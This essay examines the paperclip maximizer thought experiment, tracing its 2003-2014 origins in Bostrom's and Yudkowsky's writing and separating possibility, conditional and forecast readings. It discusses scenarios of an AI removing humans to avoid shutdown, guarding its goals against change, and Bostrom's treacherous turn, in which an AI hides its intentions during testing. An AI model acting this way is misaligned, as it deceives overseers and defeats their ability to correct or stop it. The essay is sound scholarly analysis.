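# The Paperclip Maximizer as Illustration and as Prediction

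## The paperclip story and four ways to read it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI far more intelligent than any human. The AI's only goal is to make more paperclips, and it destroys humanity in the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in 2003, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was using the same image on a mailing list that year. The thought experiment has since become the standard illustration of how advanced AI could go wrong, and people who think such worries are overblown often criticise it.

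In rough outline, a company builds an AI to run a paperclip factory. The AI is dumb at first, but it gets smarter and runs the factory better, which delights the owner. Eventually it realizes that the world could hold far more paperclips than the factory will ever make under human management. People might switch it off, which would stop it from making paperclips, so it gets rid of them. It can also make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies. It converts the planet, then launches probes to convert whatever else it can reach. The AI never hates anyone or malfunctions. The factory detail comes from Bostrom's interview with Martin Ford (2018) in *Architects of Intelligence*; other tellings omit it and start with an AI that has the goal.

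People have taken this story to prove different things, and some arguments about it are disagreements over what it was meant to prove. Distinguishing these readings requires a few technical terms.

### The terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that was better at research than the best physicists and more persuasive than the best diplomats would partly meet this definition. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not, because it could only play chess.

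An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. Most people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, so filing is an instrumental goal. For the AI in the story, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, electricity and freedom from interference are instrumental.

The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go together with more or less any final goal. A brilliant AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which doesn't imply wisdom about which ends are worth having. He allowed some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid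 might not stay intelligent for long. A footnote in the paper explains that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whichever goal one likes.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom's list also includes better technology, better thinking, and protection of the agent's final goals against change. In the paperclip story, orthogonality explains how the AI could have such a silly goal, and instrumental convergence explains why pursuing it leads to catastrophe. Even an AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources after making them, to check and recheck the count, provided it had nothing better to do and the checking didn't sacrifice anything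 that mattered to it.

Neither thesis explains how a real machine would come to have a goal that nobody wanted. Writers on AI safety describe two ways this could happen. In *outer misalignment*, the developers specify the wrong goal and the AI pursues it. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. In *inner misalignment*, the developers aim at one goal, but training produces an AI that pursues another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a video-game agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

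The terms "inner" and "outer" come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The outer problem is the gap between what the programmers intend and the training objective, which is the score that training pushes a system to raise. The inner problem is the gap between that objective and whatever the trained system is itself trying to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues confine the inner problem to systems that run their own internal search over possible plans or outputs, and the coin experiment does not show that the game agent did this. Popular usage is looser. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies "inner misalignment" to any AI that does not care about what its maker told it to care about.

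The same post shows how either failure can end in paperclips, using the example of John, who owns an AI named Mary. If John asks for as many paperclips as possible and Mary makes them, that is outer misalignment. If he asks for a holiday in Bali and Mary makes paperclips anyway, because a quirk of training gave her that goal, that is inner misalignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems, if its developers describe the goal badly and it then learns something other than what they described.

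### Four readings

On the most modest reading, the *possibility reading*, the story shows only that a highly intelligent agent with a worthless goal could exist. Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page edited by Yudkowsky and others, claims that the space of possible designs contains at least one such agent, and leaves open whether any researcher would want to build it. One coherent design is enough to confirm this reading, so a critic would have to rule out every design. The critic might show that the goal makes no sense, as with an order to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or that intelligence above some level always eliminates worthless goals. It would not count against the possibility reading if actual AI systems behaved well, however many did.

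On the *conditional reading*, the story describes what a powerful AI would do if it had such a goal. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to maximize paperclips and is "powerful enough to get its way". Bostrom reasons that such an agent might eliminate humans to stop them from switching it off, and might also want their atoms. Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, made a more general conditional claim on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Soares said that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs do not care about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

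The conditional reading does not depend on anyone ever building a paperclip maximizer. A relevant objection would argue that an agent with that goal and that power would still stop short of catastrophe. Bostrom partly concedes this in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he says that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has rivals of similar strength or lacks easy ways to gather resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow goes further. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay that Peter Salib co-wrote, reports that Gallow found logical holes in the assumption that an AI would tend to use harmful means to its ends.

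The *class forecast* is about the AIs that companies will actually build, rather than imaginary agents. It holds that advanced AI will probably end up with some goal that is worthless to humans, and paperclips stand in for whatever that goal turns out to be. Joe Carlsmith, who examines this picture without endorsing it, calls it the "generalized meaning" of paperclips: an extremely powerful optimizer aimed at a slightly wrong target may steer the universe to an outcome as good as random. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold a strong version. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's companion website, argues that training a young AI to act a certain way has little bearing on whether the mature AI pursues "weird and pointless things".

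The "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* differs from the "if" in the conditional reading, in which the bad goal is given. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose only that somebody builds a superintelligence by roughly present methods, and they predict that its goals will be bad.

No design on paper can confirm the class forecast, which depends on how people build AI: what developers aim for, how often training instils the goal they intended, and whether testers catch failures before release. The coin experiment provides a small piece of evidence about this. The agent learned a wrong goal even though its reward was correct, but the failure became less common as the experimenters made the training levels more varied. A toy game is very different from a superintelligence, so neither result should change anyone's view much. A general finding that training reliably gives highly capable systems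 goals that people can live with would refute the class forecast, but it would not affect the possibility reading.

Getting from "such an AI could exist" to "people will probably build one" therefore takes a further claim, a *bridging premise*. The need for this premise is easy to miss. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom moves from the paperclip agent to the remark that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications. That remark is about all possible goals, and it becomes a forecast only with some account of how developers and their training methods select among them.

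The last reading is the *literal forecast*, that someone will probably build an AI instructed to maximize paperclips or something equally trivial. The evidence concerns developers' plans and incentives, and nearly all of it counts against the forecast, since a company has no obvious reason to order unlimited paperclips and good reasons not to. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on the Alignment Forum, says that paperclips suited the purpose partly because such an AI is "very unlikely to be implemented". A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* similarly argues that developers who badly botched a goal would more likely have asked for something like happiness than for a quantity of physical stuff. An AI that pursued a botched version of happiness could still leave humans with nothing they value, so the class forecast can be true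 even if the literal forecast is false.

Physics teaching offers a parallel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frictionless planes among the idealizations that go into scientific models. A puck sliding along such a plane never slows down, and a student who pictures it can grasp the law that a moving object keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it. The example works even though nobody makes frictionless planes, because the teacher isn't predicting that anyone will. If someone used the same picture to predict how far a crate will slide across a warehouse floor, the law would still hold, but the answer would be absurd because that prediction requires measuring the friction.

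Similarly, the paperclip story may be a good example for the conditional reading but no help with the class forecast until someone supplies the equivalent of friction, which is an account of how training selects goals. The parallel gives critics only limited support, though, because ice is close to frictionless and the ideal plane predicts the motion of a puck on ice rather well. Whether real AI development is more like the ice or the warehouse floor is an empirical question.

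### The dispute

Hardly anyone defends the literal forecast, and many critics readily accept the possibility reading. These critics disagree with the story's defenders about whether it implies an unstated claim about probability.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses AI-safety advocates of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim, retreating to a safer one under attack, and returning to the bold one afterwards. The safe claim is that a highly intelligent AI need not be friendly. A bolder claim is that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly. The boldest is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so that a good outcome is extremely unlikely. The post blames ambiguous language rather than any intent by Bostrom to mislead. It reports an informal poll of how readers understood the orthogonality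 thesis, in which 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility instead. Because the samples are so small and the results so different, the polls are better evidence that the wording confuses people than that most of them hold the bolder view.

Other critics try to identify the hidden step. According to an account published by AI Frontiers, the classic arguments treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general pattern, in which a bad goal is much more likely than a good one if bad goals vastly outnumber good ones and there is no strong reason to expect a good one. In *Counting arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges finds the orthogonality thesis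 "basically inoffensive" in its basic form but objects to what Yudkowsky and Soares build on it.

Defenders of the story say that critics mistake an example for a forecast. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), a trade-press explainer, gives the usual reply that nobody is predicting a machine whose literal goal is paperclips. The paperclips stand for any objective that sounds reasonable but turns disastrous when a machine pursues it without limit. Bostrom likewise told Ford that the factory was a "cartoon example" that stood for a wider category of possible failures. In October 2022, Yudkowsky objected on Twitter that people had taken the story to be about humans who give an AI a foolish order, when the intended lesson was about inner misalignment. On either account, critics who answer that no sensible company would build a paperclip maximizer are refuting a prediction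 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky never made.

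## What Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote between 2003 and 2014

The few texts that introduced the paperclip story are the obvious place to look for any hidden claim about probability. Yudkowsky used the example in mailing-list messages from 2003 onwards, and Bostrom used it in papers from 2003 and 2012 and in a 2014 book. Most of the passages are only a sentence or two long, so their meaning depends heavily on small words such as "could" and "easier".

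### Two mailing-list messages

The earliest known paperclip passage is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians list, an email forum for people interested in far-reaching future technologies. He was arguing about what hostile AIs would be like. In the extract reproduced on LessWrong, he writes that he would be less disturbed if he expected such AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He adds that this goal looks stupid to humans only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. According to a separate LessWrong discussion of the story's origins, he also gave the example in the same thread of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, which Yudkowsky thought would be superhumanly effective, permanently hostile and not sentient.

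In the message, Yudkowsky describes the character of AIs that are already hostile. He gives no odds that an AI will turn out hostile, so the message fits the conditional reading best. It leans a little towards the class forecast, because he is describing hostile AIs as a class rather than a single unusual case.

The extract also doesn't explain where the goal would come from. It doesn't mention anyone ordering paperclips or a training process going wrong. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the story to be about inner misalignment, which the extract neither supports nor contradicts.

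Yudkowsky used paperclips again in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (15 February 2004), a message to SL4, a mailing list he had founded. The discussion was about whether copies of one mind, separated by light years, could stay in agreement. Paperclips were a useful example because the goal never changes. Each copy learns more about how to achieve it, and none has reason to disagree with the others about what it is. Keith Henson, his correspondent, suggested that the AI might think about what paperclips are for and start making report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. He added that if you want anything else, you "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". This is the conditional reading again, and the "of course" suggests that he thought building one on purpose would be an obvious mistake.

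### Who had the idea first

For years most of the credit went to Bostrom. Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) named him as the creator of the thought experiment, as did the LessWrong wiki at first. The revision history of the wiki's *Paperclip Maximizer* page shows that editors replaced the credit to Bostrom's 2003 paper with one to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and later credited Yudkowsky's mailing-list message instead. The April 2023 version on the Alignment Forum still credits Yudkowsky, but it describes the AI's expansion into space with a quoted phrase from Bostrom's paper, without his name beside it.

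A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look into the dates. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference held in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and archived copies of his website show that he put it online between 29 July and 5 August. Yudkowsky's message therefore came nearly five months before the paper was public. But conferences set deadlines well in advance, so Bostrom probably wrote the paper in the first half of 2003 or even in late 2002, and the two may have been writing at about the same time.

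Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an earlier and fuller message about losing control of an AI's goals and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Claude's search found no mention of paperclips on either mailing list before March 2003, which is weak evidence against his recollection. But the same search dated the first mention on SL4 to June 2004, missing the exchange with Henson there in February, so it could also have missed the message Yudkowsky remembers.

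By 2003, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been discussing the dangers of superintelligence for years. In December 1998, Bostrom warned Yudkowsky that superintelligences might not be moral if people built them wrongly. Yudkowsky, who then wanted to leave moral questions to the superintelligences, answered "I hope not." Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters and credits nobody for the paperclip example. The example could have come from a conversation, one of them could have got it from the other, or they could have thought of it separately.

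Even if Yudkowsky had the idea first and had inner misalignment in mind from the start, that would not change the meaning of what Bostrom published.

### Bostrom's 2003 paper

Paperclips appear twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the two passages do different jobs.

One mention of the paperclip maximizer is in section 2 of Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), where he lists ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. The list includes the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, which he illustrates with two examples. The first is a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt or to "liberate" itself. The second, which also seems "perfectly possible" to him, is a superintelligence with a single, "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making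 as many paperclips as it can, that would resist any attempt to change that goal.

Retellings tend to leave out the willing servant, even though it makes the passage much harder to misread. Bostrom is warning people not to project human psychology onto machines, whether a slave's resentment or a person's sense of what is worth doing. Readers would not take the servant as a prediction that AI will be devoted to us, and the paperclip maximizer has the same standing in the passage. This is the possibility reading in its plainest form.

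In Section 5, on whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, Bostrom considers how developers might fail to give it a philanthropic goal. They might decide to build it to benefit a small group. Or a well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". This "could result" in a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into factories. A subtler mistake might produce a false utopia, a world that looks attractive to people now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

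In this second passage, Bostrom moves from what sorts of mind are possible to what might cause a failure in a laboratory. The failure is roughly outer misalignment, since the error lies in the goal system that the programmers design. The passage is only a sketch of the class forecast, because he doesn't estimate how often well-meaning teams would make such a mistake, or how many of those mistakes would lead to a goal as worthless as paperclips.

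Nobody in the 2003 paper asks the AI for paperclips. Later versions add a factory owner, but in the paper the paperclip factories appear only after the AI has gone wrong. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, combines the versions. Somebody gives an AI the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, and the chapter then uses the sentence from 2003 to describe the result. This changes the example from a mistake in design to an order that the AI carries out too well.

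In the paper, Bostrom also makes claims about the likelihood of other steps. He sees no good reason to treat as negligible the chance that superintelligence will arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. If it is feasible, he thinks somebody will probably build it sooner or later. He also finds it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and quite possibly without rivals. He says only that an AI "could" get the paperclip goal, though a reader who has just read the other claims could easily take the paperclips as the last stage of a forecast.

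The paper concludes that people would minimize the overall risk by building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. This is evidence against reading the paper as a prediction of doom, since it would be a strange recommendation from someone who expected the result to be paperclips. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bostrom argues partly that humanity will probably have to take the gamble anyway, and that a superintelligence could help protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. Someone could accept that reasoning and still think the chance of failure was quite high, but nothing in the paper indicates that Bostrom did.

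### The 2012 paper

*The Superintelligent Will* opens with the same warning about projecting human psychology, and borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom argues that an AI's motives could be even less like ours than the monster's. Evolution would have given the monster some interest in food, injury and offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. One can easily conceive of an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi, or to maximize the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the region of space and time it could ever affect.

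So far, Bostrom claims only that such an AI is possible. But he goes on to say that it would be "easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with humanlike values and dispositions. He repeats this more cautiously in the conclusions, where he says that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is no less possible than a humane one and "probably technically easier" to build.

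In the 2012 paper, Bostrom says a simple goal would be easier to give an AI than humane values, a comparison that doesn't appear in the 2003 paper. The easier goal isn't necessarily the more likely one, just as people who need somewhere to live build houses even though sheds are easier to build. Ease would affect the odds if AI developers didn't much mind which goal they got, or if failed attempts to install humane values tended to leave an AI with a simple goal. Bostrom doesn't argue for either of these in the 2012 paper.

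In the footnote that limits the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility, Bostrom warns that it may be hard in practice to install "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". The word "arbitrary" implies that installing any particular goal might be difficult, even a silly one such as making paperclips. This is consistent with the sentence about simple goals, since one hard task can be easier than another. But Bostrom's warning leaves open what sort of goal an AI would have if its developers tried to install one and failed, which a forecast would need to specify.

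The best evidence that Bostrom did not intend orthogonality as a forecast is section 1.3, on predicting what a superintelligence would want and do. Critics who say that he treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals should find it inconvenient. He writes that the thesis does not make particular agents unpredictable, and he suggests several ways of predicting them:

- If the designers are competent, the AI will pursue the goal they gave it. You can then predict something about its behaviour from who will build it and what they will want.
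- If engineers create the AI by copying a human brain in software, it might inherit that person's motives, although the copying process or later enhancements could corrupt them.
- Even if you know almost nothing about the AI's final goal, instrumental convergence lets you guess at some of the means it will want.

Competent designers would produce a paperclip maximizer only if they wanted one. A copied human brain would presumably start out caring about roughly what its original cared about. Instrumental convergence applies to an AI that wants paperclips, but also to AIs with a great many other goals, so it can't be used to predict that an AI's goal will be worthless. That prediction would require an account of what goals AIs end up with when developers get the design wrong. The 2012 paper acknowledges that developers might get it wrong but offers no such account.

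Bostrom argues at length for the conditional reading, with qualifications. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. He allows that people might be able to make helpfulness its best strategy, but thinks it would turn on humans as soon as it expected to get more paperclips by destroying them than by cooperating.

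### The 2014 book

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says that he used many qualifiers such as "might", "probably" and "very likely", and that he placed each one "carefully and deliberately", which suggests they should be read closely. He also says that many of the book's points are probably wrong. The preface is already more pessimistic about goals than the earlier papers. Bostrom writes that people could in principle build a superintelligence that would protect human values, and would have strong reason to, but that controlling one in practice "looks quite difficult" and they will probably get only one chance.

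Chapter 7 largely reworks the 2012 paper. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) found little difference between the two versions of the orthogonality argument, and pointed out that the argument rests on what final goals an AI "could be" programmed to have. But Bostrom adds a new argument when he returns to the sentence about simple goals.

Bostrom notes that it is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored, while nobody knows how to write one that measures how far the world has achieved human flourishing or global justice. A simple, meaningless goal is also easier for an AI to learn. He reasons that a programmer would therefore install such a goal if he wanted to get the AI working as quickly as possible and did not care much what it did, so long as it looked intelligent.

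This is the first explicit bridging premise in these texts. Bostrom suggests that the easy goal might also be the one that gets chosen, because the person choosing is in a hurry and isn't thinking about the consequences. The premise is still conditional, because it describes what a careless programmer would do and doesn't estimate how many programmers will be careless. It also assumes that somebody picks the AI's goal and writes it in, which is a substantial assumption about how people build AI.

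In Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom combines points from the preceding chapters into one argument. The first superintelligence might gain such a lead over everyone else that its goals would decide the future. Those goals need not be humane, and a trivial goal would be a lot easier to install than a humane one. (In the 2012 paper, Bostrom had written only that it would "probably" be easier.) So unless people make a special effort, the first superintelligence may well end up with some random or simplistic goal. Whatever the goal is, the AI would probably have reason to gather resources without limit, including those that humans depend on, and the result could easily be human extinction.

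Bostrom's own book therefore contains the class forecast, and defenders who say that he only meant to show what is possible overlook it. He hedges nearly every step and admits that the argument leaves questions open, especially whether developers could shape the AI's goals or stop it from gaining a decisive lead. By "default" he means what may happen if nobody makes the effort to prevent it, which is hardly a prediction that it will happen. Several later chapters discuss what that effort might consist of, including methods of control and ways of teaching an AI values. He thinks the effort will be difficult, which makes the forecast more worrying, but he never gives it a numerical probability.

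Bostrom also answers the objection that developers would notice a bad goal during testing. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes what he calls the treacherous turn. Researchers test an AI in a sealed-off environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter, and then they let it out. In one variant, its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant and by making money. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. If Bostrom is right, good test results would be weak evidence that an AI's goal is harmless. But he presents this as something that "could be the case", and the example illustrates how tests could fail without establishing how often they would.

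### The paperclip factory

The paperclip factory comes later in chapter 8, where Bostrom discusses ways a project could fail disastrously. He calls one of them perverse instantiation. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, this happens when a programmer specifies a goal that seems benign but doesn't foresee all the ways of achieving it, and the AI achieves it in a way that people would hate. Another failure is infrastructure profusion, in which an AI converts ever more of the world into equipment for pursuing its goal. The paperclip factory is one of his examples of this.

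In the basic version, an AI that manages production at a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom then considers a more limited goal of making at least one million paperclips. The AI would still continue past a million, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, or some of the paperclips might be faulty. Making more would very slightly raise the chance of having a million good ones, which is reason enough to continue if the AI cares about nothing else.

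Bostrom then changes the goal to exactly one million paperclips. The AI now has a reason to stop making them, because one more would put it over the target. But like the AI told to make 32 in the 2012 paper, it has no reason to stop checking that it made the right number, and it can build more computers to look for errors. *Superintelligence 12* lowers the number to ten and reaches the same conclusion.

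These variants belong to the conditional reading because they take the AI's goal and its enormous power as given. They are meant to show that a sensible limit on the number of paperclips would not solve the problem. They also depend on how the AI makes decisions. Bostrom allows that it might stop if its motivation worked in some special way, or if its goal penalized having too large an effect on the world.

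In the factory version, someone does give an AI the goal of making paperclips. Critics who reply that no sensible company would order unlimited paperclips are therefore responding to an order that is in the example, but they misjudge its purpose. Bostrom uses the factory to show why an apparently harmless instruction could be dangerous, and he doesn't claim that anyone is likely to give it. His claims about likelihood are elsewhere in the book, in the remark about the hurried programmer and the argument about the default outcome, and neither depends on a paperclip factory. But the factory appears only a few pages from a heading about doom and is much easier to remember than the argument, so it's not surprising that people connect the two.

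### How the book reached the public

Bostrom's publicity for the book made this mistake easier to make. In the 2014 interview with Oxford University Press, after his remark about most possible goals, he said that developers would need to find an "exceptional" one and that nobody yet knew how. Asked whether the future would be like *The Terminator*, he described a different scenario, in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead, and then the earth becomes a giant computer that spends a billion years on some obscure calculation. He called something like that "far more likely" than a war between soldiers and robots. This is a claim about likelihood, and the giant computer resembles the paperclip maximizer. But he was comparing the scenario with a film plot he considered absurd, so the claim doesn't imply that the scenario is probable.

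Journalists went further. Chen began by suggesting that humanity's end may come from a superintelligence that just wants more paper clips, and attributed this to Bostrom. In the next sentence she explained that he had devised the example to show why it is a mistake to imagine a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd. Her article thus presents the story first as a forecast and then as a lesson about possible minds. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), published on the same day, reprinted the passage about aliens and their motives. That passage is about how strange an AI's goals could be, but the headline alone would have led readers to expect a prediction.

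The table sorts the main passages. None of them is a literal forecast.

| Passage | Date | Reading | Claim about likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Extropians message | March 2003 | Conditional, leaning towards class forecast | No |
| Bostrom, section 2: an arbitrary goal is "perfectly possible" | 2003 | Possibility | No |
| Bostrom, section 5: programmers make a big mistake | 2003 | Class forecast, in outline | Only that it "could" happen |
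| Yudkowsky to Henson | February 2004 | Conditional | No |
| Bostrom: simple goals are easier to create | 2012 | Possibility, with a step towards class forecast | No, only about difficulty |
| Bostrom: footnote on logical possibility | 2012 | Possibility | No |
| Bostrom: the hurried programmer | 2014 | Class forecast | Yes, if the programmer puts speed first |
| Bostrom: doom as the default outcome | 2014 | Class forecast | Yes, hedged, and only without a special effort |
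| Bostrom: the paperclip factory | 2014 | Conditional | No |

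## What the example shows about possible minds

On the possibility reading, the paperclip maximizer is a reply to the old and appealing idea that anything clever enough would also be good. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thought the idea common enough to need a detailed rebuttal. One of his examples is Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which argues that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. The orthogonality page on the Alignment Forum describes a version of the idea in which a paperclip maximizer, if you tried to build one, would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and decide to value all sapient life instead.

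These are claims about every sufficiently intelligent agent, so a single exception refutes them, however unlikely that exception is. Similarly, the claim that all prime numbers are odd is false because 2 is prime, even though all of the infinitely many other primes are odd.

For the same reason, the possibility reading can be right even if a paperclip maximizer is improbable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the scenario "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Organisms evolved to learn what they needed to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values built into it. That may be a good reason to doubt that a paperclip maximizer will ever exist. But it would refute the possibility reading only if every intelligence, including a designed one, had to resemble an evolved one, and even then the values that help an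 agent survive needn't be kind.

A silly goal is useful here because nobody wonders whether an AI that pursues paperclips has understood something we have missed. You might wonder that if the imaginary AI's goal were to accumulate knowledge or to replace humans with some happier species.

The same logic counts against the pessimistic view, held by some people, that any AI will end up caring only about its own survival, however it is built. The willing servant in Bostrom's 2003 paper is a counterexample. The Alignment Forum page concludes both that it is possible to build a nice AI and that a botched attempt could produce one that doesn't become nice on its own.

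But the orthogonality thesis claims that intelligent agents could have more or less any goal, which is a much stronger claim than that not all of them have good goals. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on an earlier version of the page, Anton Geraschenko objected that there are other positions between the two. For example, the Alignment Forum page reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals could last in a powerful AI, and that human-friendly ones might not be among them. One counterexample is enough to establish the more modest version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which is that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have any other particular final goal.

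### The aliens' offer

On the Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky and his co-editors use a thought experiment to answer the natural intuition that a mind caring only about paperclips must be missing something, and that the lack would also make it bad at science or strategy.

Suppose aliens came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would know how to respond, and they wouldn't need to find paperclips interesting to do it. They would need to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for plans that would produce many. They would also keep eating, because starving workers can't make paperclips.

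An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions as someone paid to make them, and act on the answers. Its reasoning about mines and steel would be the same. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, makes the argument with tiny titanium cubes. A person who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop because cubes are boring, unless something else would pay equally well. For any mind that could work out how to make cubes for money, there could be another that acts on the same calculations directly, without needing the money as a reason. Such an AI might do very well on a written ethics exam without ever using ethics to decide what to do.

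The argument covers only goals that a paid human could make progress on, such as making paperclips. If the aliens instead paid people whenever a hash of the quantum state of the universe (a kind of numerical fingerprint) came out as zero, nobody would know how to earn the money.

The argument still has a gap, because the humans paid to make paperclips keep all their ordinary values. They want the money for the sake of everything else they care about. Curiosity or affection for colleagues may keep their minds in working order, and a creature without such things might be a poor scientist. The Alignment Forum page answers that if curiosity helps to make paperclips, a clever paperclip maximizer will see this and do research for the sake of making paperclips later. That addresses what the agent would choose to do once it was intelligent, but not whether a mind could have become intelligent without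 caring about anything else along the way.

### Hume, and what to do if Hume was wrong

Bostrom supports the thesis with an idea from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Knowing that it's raining won't make you take an umbrella unless you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including facts about right and wrong, and not act on them because it had no desire to.

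Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom offers three ways in which the thesis could survive without him:

- Some beliefs may be able to motivate an agent, but a strong enough standing desire could override them.
- An agent may be able to become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring those particular beliefs.
- It may be possible to build a powerful problem-solver so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires, and to point it at any goal.

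Only one of these arguments needs to work, but they all rely on Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence, which he defends with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

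According to the Alignment Forum page, it makes no practical difference whether we call a mind with worthless goals intelligent. An agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is equally powerful either way. This is the page's reply to a critic who could object that the argument works only by defining intelligence to include such minds.

Olle Häggström presents a more ambitious argument from intelligence to goodness. If there are objective moral truths and it is possible to know them, a superintelligence would know them. If moral internalism is also true, nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then seem to be motivated to do the right thing. These premises have considerable support among specialists in metaethics. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a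 2020 survey in which about 65% of them leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism, though slightly more leaned against internalism than towards it.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists already have to account for people who can discuss right and wrong expertly but don't care about either. They usually accept that such people exist but say that they aren't making genuine moral judgements. They could likewise accept that an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips is possible, but say that it is insincere.

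### From imagining a mind to constructing one

The arguments so far ask you to picture a mind and notice nothing wrong with it, but people can picture things that turn out to be impossible. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians looked for a way to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. They could easily imagine the finished drawing, but that picture left out the steps needed to make it, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such steps exist. A picture of a paperclip maximizer similarly leaves out how it thinks, so it could hide a conflict between great intelligence and a worthless goal.

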